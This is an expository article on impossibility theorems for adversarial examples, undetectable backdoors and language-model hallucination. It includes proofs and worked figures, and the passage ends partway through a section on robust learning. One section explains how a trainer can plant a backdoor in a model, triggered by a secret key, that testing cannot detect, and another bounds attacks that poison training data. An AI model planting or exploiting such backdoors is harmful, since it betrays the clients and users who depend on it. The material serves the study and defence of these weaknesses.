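# Impossibility theorems for adversarial examples, undetectable backdoors and hallucination

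## What an impossibility theorem can say about an AI system

An impossibility theorem is a proof that a certain problem cannot be solved under stated conditions. The most famous ones come from logic. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will ever stop. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) collects several dozen such results and conjectures relevant to AI. Three families of these theorems concern failures that machine learning systems already show. The first derives the mistakes of image classifiers from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, the second uses cryptography to hide a backdoor inside a model, and the third shows that a language model fitted closely to its training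 text must sometimes state falsehoods.

### A photo, a loan and a birthday

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list, such as the name of the animal in it. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has changed slightly, on purpose, so that a model gets it wrong. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes the changes as "intentionally worst-case", so a photograph that a classifier gets wrong because it happens to be blurred doesn't count. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that they could make a network misclassify an image with a change that a person would hardly notice. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of the field, shows the best-known case, in which the network GoogLeNet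 correctly labeled a picture of a panda but labeled an altered copy a gibbon, with high confidence.

The size of a change to a picture depends on how it is measured. A computer stores a color photograph as three numbers for each pixel, so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers. One common distance between two pictures is the largest change to any single number. Another is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which extends ordinary straight-line distance to 150,528 dimensions. The two distances can rank changes differently. Raising every value by one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255 gives a largest change of 1 and a Euclidean distance of about 388, while changing only one value, from 0 to 255, gives 255 for both. A result for one distance may not hold for another, so a theorem about small changes has to specify its distance and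 its perturbation budget, the largest change, measured by that distance, that the attacker may make.

The loan classifier comes from a thought experiment in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022). A bank pays an outside company, "Snoogle", to train a program that approves or refuses loans based on a customer's name, age, income and address and the amount requested. The program does well when the bank tests it on applications that Snoogle has not seen. But Snoogle has built in a backdoor. Anyone with a secret, called the backdoor key, can get any application approved by adjusting the last few digits of the requested amount, and Snoogle can sell that service to applicants. The feature of the input that activates the backdoor, here a pattern in those digits, is called the trigger. If the bank ought to have refused the loan, the altered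 application is also an adversarial example, but it works because somebody designed the weakness.

A hallucination is a plausible false statement produced by a language model, and it doesn't require an attacker. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai was born in autumn.

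Developers build such a model in two stages, and the difference between them matters for what the theorems cover. In pretraining, the model learns from a huge body of text to predict the next word by assigning a probability to each possible continuation. The result is a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, often using human ratings of its answers, partly to reduce hallucination. The chatbots that people use are post-trained models.

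### What "for every model there is an input" means

Many impossibility theorems have the form "for every model there is an input on which it fails". The input may depend on the model, so such a theorem does not imply that one input defeats all models. (Szegedy and colleagues found that the same altered picture can fool a second network trained on different data, but that is an experimental result and does not follow from the form of the theorem.) The theorem does imply that correcting a model on the inputs where it fails cannot remove every failure, because each correction produces a new model to which the theorem applies again.

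This wording leaves open how many such inputs there are, whether anyone will ever meet one, and how hard they are to find. Even if there are infinitely many, the chance of meeting one can be tiny. Suppose someone draws a positive whole number at random, with probability 1/2 for 1, 1/4 for 2, 1/8 for 3 and so on. There are infinitely many numbers above 20, but the chance of drawing any of them is about one in a million. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) use a similar example in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* to respond to a well-publicized theorem that every language model hallucinates on infinitely many inputs. They accept the theorem and prove a stronger version of it, but they object to readers taking "infinitely many" to mean "often".

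### Existence, search, rate and detection

Four claims about a failure are easy to confuse: that it exists, that someone can find it efficiently, that it happens at a stated rate, and that nobody can detect it. The first is the weakest, because the other three presuppose it, and each of those three needs its own proof.

Computer scientists usually call a search efficient if it runs in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, n. For an input of size 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million steps. A method that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, which would take a machine doing a billion steps a second about forty trillion years. The definition is rough, since a method that takes n⁵⁰ steps is polynomial but impractical. Still, it separates what attackers might do from what they could do only in principle.

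Encryption relies on the fact that an attack can exist without being efficient to find. When a short key protects a long message, an attacker with unlimited time could find the key by trying every possibility. The message's security therefore depends on a hardness assumption, an unproved but widely tested belief that no efficient algorithm solves a given problem. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) applies this idea to classifiers. It constructs a learning task in which adversarial examples are abundant, but no polynomial-time attacker can find them without breaking a standard cryptographic assumption. Each input carries a digital signature, a short code that is easy to check and infeasible to forge, and the classifier rejects any input whose signature does not match.

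That task is artificial, and adversarial examples are easy to find in some other settings. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018) gives a polynomial-time attack for the case where the components of an input vary independently and the classifier already makes some constant share of errors. For convolutional networks, a standard design for images, a 2025 proof established only that adversarial examples exist when the network's weights are random. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, then proved that they are also easy to find. Under somewhat stricter conditions on the network's shape, a single step of gradient descent (one move in the direction that changes the output fastest) reaches one with probability at least 0.95. The proof covers networks that have not yet been trained, which limits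 what it implies about trained ones.

A claim about how often a model errs, unlike a claim that errors exist, must specify how often each input occurs. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows that if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear there exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. The same theorem gives no such bound for the capitals of countries, which appear in the data repeatedly.

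This bound on the rate depends on calibration, the agreement between the probabilities a model assigns to events and how often those events occur. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days she gives a 70% chance of rain, and the same holds for her 10% days and her 40% days. She can be perfectly calibrated without knowing which days will be wet, for example by saying "30%" every morning in a town where it rains on three days in ten. Pretraining pushes a base model toward calibration, because a model whose probabilities are systematically too high or too low could improve its training score by rescaling them. The theorem needs only a weak form of calibration, a match at one particular probability threshold.

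A backdoor is undetectable only relative to an inspector, who in the work of Goldwasser and colleagues may run any polynomial-time test. It is black-box undetectable if an inspector who can only submit inputs and read the outputs cannot tell the backdoored model from a clean one. It is white-box undetectable if even an inspector with the complete model, including its weights, cannot tell them apart. Both results rest on hardness assumptions, so they do not cover an inspector with unlimited computing time. The bank's accuracy check misses the backdoor because a random sample of ordinary applications will almost certainly contain none that trigger it, whereas the holder of the backdoor key can find a failure effortlessly. A client might still disable an undetectable backdoor without ever learning that it was there.

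### How a valid theorem can fail to bind a real system

Physicists call impossibility theorems no-go theorems, and Dardashti (2021) writes in *No-go Theorems* that they have stopped whole research programs. nLab's *no-go theorem*, an entry in an online reference work on mathematics and physics, notes that they also often serve to expose loopholes, because they depend on assumptions. Brcic and Yampolskiy similarly found some of the AI results too specific, or too dependent on implicit assumptions, to apply widely.

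The most obvious reason an impossibility theorem may not apply to an AI system is that one of its assumptions is false for that system. Nearly everyone agrees that this is true of the no-free-lunch theorem in machine learning. The theorem states that all learning algorithms do equally well on unseen examples when their performance is averaged over every possible labeling, with equal weight on each. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) points out that this weighting makes tomorrow's sky as likely to be green as blue, even after a thousand years of blue skies. The proof is correct, but its assumption doesn't describe the real world. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the problems people care about share a lot of structure, and that neural networks are well suited to it.

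A less obvious case arose in 2024, when Iris van Rooij and colleagues announced a proof that nobody can feasibly build human-like AI by learning from data. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, pointed out that the announced claim concerns data on human behavior, whereas the proof concerns a learner that must cope with any data that an efficient process could generate. Guerzhoy tests the argument by replacing "human-like behavior" with "recognizing the images in ImageNet", a well-known photo collection. The proof works equally well after this change, so it would also rule out learning to classify those images, which networks have done since 2012. Every learner fails on some data, but this is no evidence that it fails on the data of interest. Garg and colleagues raise the same doubt about the geometric theorems on adversarial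 examples, which cover mathematically convenient distributions such as the many-dimensional bell curve. Nobody has a comparably exact description of natural images.

A theorem that rests on a false assumption doesn't prove that a system will fail, but the system may still fail. Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial examples by experiment, and those examples would still fool networks even if every theorem about them relied on an inaccurate model of photographs. Guerzhoy notes that he has not proved the opposite of the claim he criticizes.

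A theorem can also apply to a system but guarantee only failures too rare to matter. Suzuki and colleagues prove that, with enough correct training data, a suitable method can make the probability of hallucination arbitrarily small, even though it still hallucinates on infinitely many inputs. Their method memorizes questions and answers, and the data it needs grows exponentially with question length, so it is not a practical way to improve chatbots. But the proof shows that the existence of infinitely many failures does not determine how often a system fails. The result doesn't contradict lower bounds on the hallucination rate for a given amount of data, such as the one about birthdays.

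Failures that are rare in normal use can still be common when an adversary chooses the inputs. Applications that trigger Snoogle's backdoor are a tiny fraction of ordinary loan applications, but Snoogle's customers will submit them deliberately. An average over normal use is therefore the right measure of how often a language model invents birthdays, but not of a bank's risk from an attacker.

The remaining loophole is for the system to do something that the theorem leaves out. For hallucination, the obvious option is to abstain, for example by saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues describe a program that looks up a fixed list of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise says that it doesn't know. It never hallucinates, which is consistent with their theorem because the program is not calibrated in the sense that the theorem requires. Because models can abstain,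 OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, flatly denies that hallucinations are inevitable. That is correct, but a program that said "I don't know" to everything would also never hallucinate, so it is more useful to ask how many good answers a system must give up to avoid the bad ones. Some systems also cannot abstain, such as the software mentioned by Garg and colleagues that reads traffic signs and has to decide on something, however suspicious the image looks.

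Looking things up is another such option. A model with a search engine can find a published birthday that its training data lacked, but if the birthday was never published, the model must still guess or abstain.

The corresponding option against backdoors is to control training. Goldwasser and colleagues prove their strongest results for a malicious trainer who runs the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A bank could prevent this attack by supplying the random numbers itself and requiring proof that the trainer used them. Producing that proof takes the trainer considerably more work than training alone. The bank must also know which procedure to ask for, and it may not if it hired Snoogle for its expertise as well as its computers.

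## Proofs that every classifier has adversarial examples

In 2018, four groups of researchers published proofs that adversarial examples must exist for broad kinds of classification problems, whatever the classifier's design. The proofs cover different data and define adversarial examples differently, but all four rely on concentration of measure. In a space with many dimensions, a set that holds half the probability needs to expand only slightly to contain almost all of it. Paul Lévy had described this effect for spheres by 1951.

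### Expanding half of a sphere

The southern hemisphere covers half the surface of a globe. If we expand it to include every point at most a tenth of the globe's radius away, measured along the surface, its border moves from the equator to almost 6 degrees north. The expanded set still covers only 55% of the globe.

Now do the same on a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, which is how many numbers make up a color picture of 32 by 32 pixels. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, take a bound from the mathematical literature for a sphere in n dimensions. If a half-sphere expands by a distance e, the share of the sphere that stays outside is at most

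√(π/8) × exp(−(n − 1)e²/2),

where exp(x) means 2.718 to the power x. For n = 3,072 and e = 0.1 this comes to about one part in seven million.

On a unit sphere, the squares of a point's coordinates add up to 1. With 3,072 coordinates, the average square is 1/3,072, so a typical coordinate is only about 0.018 in size. A point's height above the equator is one of its coordinates, so a band 0.1 wide around the equator contains nearly all the points. This holds for every equator one could draw.

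A classifier's regions need not be hemispheres, so the proofs use isoperimetry to cover other shapes. By the classical isoperimetric inequality, the ball has the smallest surface area of all shapes with a given volume. By Lévy's version for the sphere, a hemisphere grows least when expanded by a given distance, among all sets that cover at least half the sphere. Stripes or scattered specks with the same total area have more border, so they grow at least as much. The bound for the hemisphere therefore holds for any set that covers at least half the sphere, and the theorems need no information about the shape of a classifier's boundaries.

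A similar inequality holds for the n-dimensional normal distribution in which each coordinate is an independent standard normal draw. Here the slowest-growing sets are half-spaces, which contain everything on one side of a flat cut. If Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below a, then expanding a set of probability Φ(a) by a distance e gives a set of probability at least Φ(a + e). A set with half the probability has a = 0, so expanding it by 2 raises its probability to at least Φ(2), or 97.7%. This bound doesn't depend on n, but a typical point lies about √n from the center, so a step of 2 is relatively smaller in higher dimensions. In 10,000 dimensions, it is about 2% of that distance.

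### Three meanings of "wrong"

The theorems do not all define an adversarial example the same way. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) distinguishes three definitions. Under the prediction-change definition, an altered input is an adversarial example if the model gives it a different label from the one it gave the original. Under the error-region definition, it is one if the model's label differs from the true label of the altered input. Under the corrupted-instance definition, it is one if the model's label differs from the true label of the original.

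The three definitions agree for most pictures. GoogLeNet labelled the original panda correctly, and the altered copy still shows a panda, so the copy it labels "gibbon" is an adversarial example under all three. The definitions can differ when the change alters the correct answer. Suppose a bank's rule is to lend to anyone who earns at least 30,000, and its program applies the rule perfectly. Changing the income on an application from 29,999 to 30,000 turns a refusal into an approval. The altered application is an adversarial example under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions, but not under the error-region definition, because approval is correct for an income of 30,000.

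A perfect classifier thus has no error-region adversarial examples, so any theorem that uses this definition must assume that the classifier makes some errors. Theorems that use the other definitions can also cover perfect classifiers, but some of the examples they guarantee may be inputs that actually belong to another class. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) divides the earlier literature similarly, into proofs that derive adversarial examples from test error and proofs that hold for any classifier.

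### When the classifier already makes some errors

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied an artificial problem with two concentric spheres in n dimensions. Each input is a point at distance 1 or 1.3 from the center, with equal probability and in a random direction, and the classifier has to determine which sphere it is on. Their theorem covers any classifier that gets a share p of the inner sphere right, where ½ ≤ p < 1. For such a classifier, the average Euclidean distance from a point on the inner sphere to the nearest misclassified point is at most about Φ⁻¹(p)/√n, where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal draw falls below with probability p.

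If a classifier is 99% accurate on random points from the unit sphere in 500 dimensions, the average distance from a point to the nearest error is at most about 0.10. Two random points on this sphere are typically 1.41 apart. Cutting the error rate from one in a hundred to one in a million only raises the limit to about 0.21.

Suppose a classifier gets a fixed fraction of the points on a unit sphere wrong. By an isoperimetric inequality, the average distance from a point on the sphere to the nearest error is greatest when the errors form a single cap around a pole. In 500 dimensions, a cap with 1% of the sphere's area reaches down to a height of about 0.10 above the equator. Most points lie close to the equator, so even with this arrangement most points are close to an error.

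Gilmer and colleagues then trained networks on this problem. One was trained on 50 million points and made no errors on 20 million new ones. They still found misclassified points by searching from random starting points on the inner sphere, at an average distance of 0.18. The search stayed on the sphere, so the true label never changed. Errors can thus be too rare to turn up in 20 million trials and still lie close to almost every input. Across 60 networks of three designs, the average distance came close to the theoretical maximum for their error rates, so only making fewer errors could have increased it much.

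A classifier can also make no errors at all on this task. A rule that classifies inputs by whether their distance from the center exceeds 1.15 is perfect, and no change smaller than 0.15 alters its answer. Gilmer and colleagues found that a network built from squared terms, which suits the problem, learned a perfect solution from 50 million points. Trained on one million points, the same design made no errors on 20 million test points, but most of its 500 coefficients lay outside the range that perfect accuracy requires, so adversarial examples remained. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that learns a nearly perfect and robust classifier for these spheres from a modest amount of data. The theorem therefore ties adversarial examples to ordinary errors but doesn't show that either is unavoidable.

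In *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) extended this kind of result from the sphere to every space with concentration of measure. A space's concentration function α(b) is the largest share of the probability that can remain outside a set holding at least half of it after the set expands by b. The result uses the space's own distance and applies to any data distribution for which α falls quickly and any classifier with an error rate above α(b₁) for some budget b₁.

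The proof expands the error region twice. Suppose the classifier errs on 1% of inputs and α(b₁) is less than 1%. Consider the inputs that lie farther than b₁ from every error. If they held at least half the probability, expanding them by b₁ would cover more than 99% of the space and so include an error, which is a contradiction. Therefore, more than half of all inputs lie within b₁ of an error. Expanding this set by b₂ covers all inputs except at most a share α(b₂), so an attacker with the budget b₁ + b₂ can reach an error from almost anywhere.

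This applies to many spaces, including the sphere, the bell curve, the cube and the solid ball with Euclidean distance, and the set of all orderings of n objects. It also applies to every space whose n components vary independently, if distance means the number of components that differ. For that case, a known inequality can be used to calculate how many changes are enough for an attack. With 3,072 independent components and a 1% error rate, an attacker who may change 169 components, or 5.5% of them, can cause an error on at least 99% of inputs. With 150,528 components, the attacker needs 1,178 changes, which is less than 0.8% of the total.

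Neighboring pixels in a photograph have similar values, so this last case doesn't describe photographs. The theorem covers error rates that shrink more slowly than exponentially as the dimension grows, including any constant rate, but not error rates that are exponentially small or zero. The proof shows only that nearby errors exist. Showing that they can be found efficiently requires a separate argument, such as the polynomial-time attack for independent components.

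Training data have the same geometry, because a set of m independent training examples is a point in a space with m independent components. Mahloujifar and colleagues use this to prove that attacks that tamper with training data exist. If a deterministic learning method trained on a million examples gets a particular input wrong for 1% of random training sets, an attacker can raise that to 99% by replacing about 3,000 of the examples with other correctly labeled ones. The attacker has to see the whole training set first and know which input to target.

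### When images come from a smooth generator

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) drops the assumption that the classifier makes errors but makes a stronger assumption about the data. It models an image as the output of a generator, a function that turns a list of d independent standard normal random numbers, called the latent vector, into an image. The generator is smooth, meaning that moving the latent vector by a distance t moves the image by at most L times t, for some constant L. Image generators of the period worked much like this. The result applies to any classifier that gives no single label to more than half of the images, and the distance between images can come from any norm. The paper uses the prediction-change definition, so the result doesn't depend on true labels.

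Under these conditions, the share of images whose label changes somewhere within a distance η is at least

1 − √(π/2) × exp(−η²/(2L²)).

For η = 2L this is 83%. To judge whether 2L is small, Fawzi and colleagues scale the pictures so that their average length equals that of the latent vectors, about √d. With L = 1, the distance 2L is 20% of a typical picture's length when d is 100 and 2% when d is 10,000.

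The proof begins with the latent vectors. For any label, those that lead to other labels have at least half of the total probability under the Gaussian distribution. Expanding this set by a distance of η/L covers almost all the rest, so most latent vectors have another within that distance that leads to a different label. The generator turns the two vectors into pictures no more than η apart. Both pictures are outputs of the generator, so a filter that rejects unnatural images would let the altered one through. A classifier is most robust when it divides the latent vectors with a hyperplane. The theorem's general bound then holds with equality if the generator moves pictures as much as the smoothness condition allows.

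The theorem also extends to pairs of classifiers. If two classifiers disagree on at most a share δ of images, and every label covers somewhat less than half of the images, the same change to an image alters both answers for nearly as many images as with one classifier. The guaranteed share falls by only 2δ, for example from 83% to 81% when the classifiers disagree on 1% of images. This offers a reason, at least for data of this kind, why Szegedy and colleagues found in experiments that altered pictures often fool a second network.

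"Any classifier" includes a person who sorts pictures by eye. If natural images came from a smooth generator with many latent dimensions, small changes would alter what people see in them. Fawzi and colleagues accept that either people are easy to fool too, or natural images don't come from such a generator. Most researchers in the field assume that human vision withstands small changes, so for them the theorem is better evidence about natural images than about neural networks. Fawzi and colleagues also point out that a small distance between two pictures isn't the same as an imperceptible difference.

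Actual networks are far more fragile than the bound requires. Using a generator with 100 latent dimensions trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs, Fawzi and colleagues calculated that a quarter of the images must have an adversarial example within a distance of 10% of the image's norm. For each of the three networks they attacked, a quarter of the images had one within 0.2%. Even if the theorem's assumptions hold, most of that fragility must have some other cause.

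### The bound for the cube

Shafahi and colleagues worked directly with pixel values instead of using a generator. If every value lies between 0 and 1, a picture made of n numbers is a point in an n-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. Each class of pictures has a probability density on this cube. A class spread evenly over the whole cube has a density of 1 everywhere, and a class spread evenly over half the cube has a density of 2 in that half. Their result depends on the peak density, U.

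The theorem applies to any classifier that labels every point of the cube, and to any class i whose decision region, the part of the cube labeled i, fills less than half of it. With three or more classes this can fail for at most one class. An altered input counts as adversarial if its label differs from the class of the original, which is the corrupted-instance definition. A random point of class i is then either misclassified or has an adversarial example within Euclidean distance e, with probability at least

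1 − U × exp(−πe²) / (2πe).

The published theorem has 2π instead of π in the exponent. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) identified this as a typo and derived the correct form from the original proof.

The proof follows the same pattern as before. The points that the classifier does not label i fill at least half the cube. If that set is expanded by e, the points still outside it form the safe part of region i, where the classifier is right and no attack within the budget succeeds. The volume of this safe part is at most exp(−πe²)/(2πe). Since the density of class i never exceeds U, the probability that a point from the class falls there is at most U times that volume.

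Shafahi and colleagues get the volume bound by carrying the inequality for the bell curve over to the cube. They replace each standard normal number with its percentile, written as a fraction, which turns the bell curve into a uniform distribution over the cube. This shrinks every distance by a factor of at least √(2π), or about 2.5, so sets in the cube expand at least that much faster than the corresponding sets under the bell curve.

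With U = 1 and e = 1, the fraction is exp(−π)/(2π), which is about 0.0069, so the probability is at least 99.3%. For a picture of 3,072 numbers, the cube's diagonal is √3,072, or about 55, so a distance of 1 is less than 2% of it. If that distance is spread evenly over the picture, each number changes by 0.018, or 4.6 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. For a picture of 150,528 numbers, the same guarantee requires an average change of less than one step.

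The case U = 1 is a little misleading, though. A class with a peak density of 1 has to cover the whole cube evenly, and since its decision region fills less than half the cube, the classifier simply gets more than half of the class wrong. Two classes that each fill one half of the cube make a fairer example. Then U is 2, a perfect classifier exists, and the bound at e = 1 is still 98.6%. (The decision regions here fill exactly half the cube, which the theorem also allows.)

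Such a perfect classifier fails because the classes lie close together. Almost every point of one class has a point of the other within a distance of 1, and moving from one to the other changes the true label as well as the classifier's answer. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* builds on proofs that use this closeness through a branch of mathematics called optimal transport. These proofs pair inputs from different classes that an attacker could turn into the same altered input. A classifier gives the altered input only one label, so it must be wrong about at least one member of each pair. The more of the data that can be paired this way, the higher the error rate under attack, even for the best possible classifier.

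The choice of distance matters a great deal in the cube. If the budget limits the largest change to any single number, the formula stays the same, but it guarantees almost nothing for the values of e that are now of interest, which are well below 1. At a budget of 8 steps out of 255, e is about 0.03 and the lower bound on the probability is below zero even for U = 1. A better proof wouldn't help much, because if two classes differ only in whether one particular number is above or below 0.5, a change of at most 0.03 per number can move only about 6% of the inputs across the boundary.

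Shafahi and colleagues prove a separate bound of 1 − 2U × exp(−k²/n) for attackers who may change up to k numbers by any amount. With two classes that each fill half the cube, changing 136 of the 3,072 numbers is enough for the bound to reach 99%.

These theorems don't apply to a classifier that may answer "I don't know", because the regions it labels can be tiny. Shafahi and colleagues note that an attacker could still push ordinary pictures into the "don't know" region. This would make the classifier useless, though it wouldn't mislabel the pictures.

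### What happens when a class fills little of the cube

The weak point of the bound is the factor U. If a class occupies only a share 2⁻ⁿ of the cube, its average density there is 2ⁿ, so U is at least 2ⁿ. For n = 3,072, 2ⁿ has 925 digits, and the exponential in the formula becomes small enough to cancel it only when e reaches about 26, almost half the cube's diagonal. Below that distance the guaranteed probability is negative, so the theorem gives no information. A distance of 26 corresponds to changing every number in the picture by about 120 steps out of 255, which could turn most pictures into a gray blur.

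A class can easily occupy a share of the cube as small as 2⁻ⁿ. For example, a class of dark pictures in which every number is below one half occupies exactly that share. Even if each number could use 90% of its range, the class would fill so little of the cube that the theorem would give no information about distances below roughly 10.

This also explains why more pixels alone don't make a classification problem harder to defend. Shafahi and colleagues consider enlarging pictures of handwritten digits by replacing every pixel with a block of four identical ones. The enlarged pictures have four times as many dimensions, but the distance needed to fool every possible classifier exactly doubles, and so does the length of each picture, so the ratio between them stays the same. The extra dimensions strengthen the exponential term in the bound, but the enlarged pictures fill a much smaller fraction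 of their cube, so U grows enough to cancel the gain.

A class can still have adversarial examples when the bound gives no information about it. If all the classes consist of dark pictures, for example, one can stretch their corner of the cube to full size and apply the theorem there. If stretching doubles all lengths, adversarial examples at a distance of 1 in the stretched cube are only 0.5 away in the original. A class is protected only if its small region also lies far from the regions of the other classes. Several researchers have since built on this to prove that robust classifiers can exist for localized distributions, which put almost all their probability on a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with the dimension. Shafahi and colleagues call the question in their title ill-posed, because the limits on robustness depend on the dataset, the strength of the attacker and the choice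 of distance. They add that nobody can know the exact properties of real image distributions.

### Attacks that aim at a chosen class

The theorems so far guarantee some wrong label, but an attacker may want a particular one, such as having a stop sign classified as a speed limit sign. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extended the cube theorem to these targeted attacks. They assume that every label's decision region fills at least a fixed share V₀ of the cube for every n. A random point of class i then lies within distance e + e₀ of the target region with probability at least 1 − U × exp(−πe²), where the extra distance e₀ is about √(ln(1/V₀)/π).

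The proof expands the target region twice, as Mahloujifar and colleagues did with the error region. The first expansion, by e₀, makes the region large enough to apply concentration of measure, and the second, by e, takes in almost everything else. The extra distance e₀ is small, about 1.5 if the target label covers only a thousandth of the cube. With two classes that hold about half the cube each and a target label this rare, a distance of about 2.8 brings 99% of points to the target, compared with about 1.05 for an attacker who accepts any wrong label. If the attacker is allowed a fixed average change per number, the total allowed distance grows with √n while e₀ stays the same, so the extra distance needed to choose the label becomes negligible in large pictures.

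Mahloujifar and colleagues had already proved a result of this kind in an appendix to *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*. They show that if a label covers a constant share of the probability in a concentrated space, a small change can bring almost any input to that label. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues write that they know of no earlier result of this kind. The 2026 theorem adds an explicit bound, for the cube, on the extra change needed to reach a chosen label.

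The new theorem has the same problem with U, and its assumption about V₀ has a similar one. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues defend the assumption by noting that m decision regions must each fill 1/m of the cube on average, but this doesn't limit how small any one region can be. Most points of the cube look like random static, and a classifier can be accurate on photographs without giving every label a fixed share of the static. If the target label covers only 2⁻ⁿ of the cube, then for n = 3,072 the extra distance e₀ is again about 26.

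## Proofs that robust classifiers exist, and what they cost to learn

The bounds for spheres and cubes don't rule out robust classifiers when a class fills only an exponentially small part of the space. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, proved that a classifier can withstand small changes on most inputs only if at least one class is localized in this way. They also proved that robust classifiers exist for localized classes that lie far enough apart.

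Other theorems give lower bounds on the training examples, parameters or computing time needed to find a robust classifier, even when one exists.

### Peeling a high-dimensional ball

Peeling a tenth of the radius off an orange leaves 0.9³, or 73%, of its volume, but peeling the same fraction of the radius off a ball in 3,072 dimensions leaves 0.9³⁰⁷², which is less than one part in 10¹⁴⁰.

Pal and colleagues put all inputs inside an n-dimensional ball of radius 1 and let the attacker move an input by a Euclidean distance of up to e. If we remove every point within e of the border from the region that a classifier labels "cat", no attack can push the remaining points out of the region. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality, a classical result on the volumes of combined shapes, implies that these points fill at most (1 − e)ⁿ of the region's volume, whatever the region's shape. So if the classifier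 withstands attack on 99% of cats, then 99% of cats lie in this tiny part of the region.

This conclusion follows partly from the proof's assumption that no attack can push an input out of the ball. Every input must then lie within 1 − e of the center, which alone confines the data to a share (1 − e)ⁿ of the ball. The theorem adds that a class occupies an equally tiny share of its own decision region, which matters most when that region is small. A program that answers "dog" to everything is robust on 95% of inputs if 95% of them are dogs. Its decision region for "dog" is the whole ball, so the theorem adds nothing to the assumption here.

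Localization alone doesn't guarantee a robust classifier, because two classes could share the same tiny region, and then even an accurate classifier might not exist. Suppose each class has a home region that contains almost all its inputs, and few inputs of any class lie within 2e of another class's home region. A classifier can then label everything within e of a home region with that region's class. It fails only on the few inputs that lie outside their home region or too close to another one. The construction doesn't depend on the volume of the home regions, but small volume follows from the separation, because in high dimensions two regions can be far apart only if at least one of them is tiny.

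### Two classes on flat subspaces

In one example, each input is a list of 3,072 numbers between −1 and 1. In class A, the first 1,536 numbers are random and the rest are zero, and class B is the reverse. Each class lies on a subspace with half the dimensions of the cube of possible inputs. A classifier that compares the sums of squares of the two halves is always right.

The first half of a typical class A input has a length of about 22.6, the square root of 1,536/3. The shortest change that makes the two halves equally long has length 22.6/√2, or 16, so an attacker limited to changes of length 15 fails on almost every input. If two classes instead fill opposite halves of this cube, any classifier has at least one class in which changes of length 2 or less can make it misclassify 98.6% of the inputs.

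Even if each zero can vary by up to 0.1 in either direction, the class fills 10⁻¹⁵³⁶ of the cube, and the typical safe distance falls only to about 14.

Pal and colleagues' example is less favorable. Its classes are two thin slabs, one with its first coordinate near zero and the other with its second coordinate near zero. The vulnerable fraction of inputs is at most about 2e, or 10% for a budget of e = 0.05. Each slab is thin in only one dimension, so its volume shrinks exponentially with n only if its thickness does. Two classes that fill opposite halves of the cube do better at this budget, with 5% of inputs vulnerable. Localization adds much robustness only when the data are thin in many dimensions.

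The existence theorem gives no general method for finding the classifier. For data near several subspaces, Pal and colleagues built one that writes each input as a combination of training examples and chooses the label by a vote among the examples used. It labeled about 97% of a sample of handwritten digits correctly, and each label provably stays the same throughout a many-sided region around the input. Its theory assumes clean training examples that lie exactly on the subspaces, which may not be true of real pictures.

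Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, listed four possible reasons why every known classifier was vulnerable. Perhaps no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computing time, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet. They counted human vision as evidence against the first.

### Extra training examples

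*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies a model in which the inputs of each of two classes form a round Gaussian cloud. The clouds have opposite centers, with coordinates about 1 in size, and the noise in each of the n coordinates is of order n^(1/4). For images with 784 pixels, like those in the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, n^(1/4) is 5.3, so in the hardest case the theorem covers, a single coordinate is weak evidence of the class.

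One labeled example is still enough for 99% accuracy. The learner uses it as a template and labels each new input by whether the two correlate positively or negatively. The small agreements across all the coordinates add up, while the noise largely cancels. But an attacker who may change every coordinate by up to e can shift each one to weaken that correlation, and those shifts add up too. Averaging m examples reduces the noise in the template by a factor of √m, and the averaged template becomes robust once m reaches the order of e²√n.

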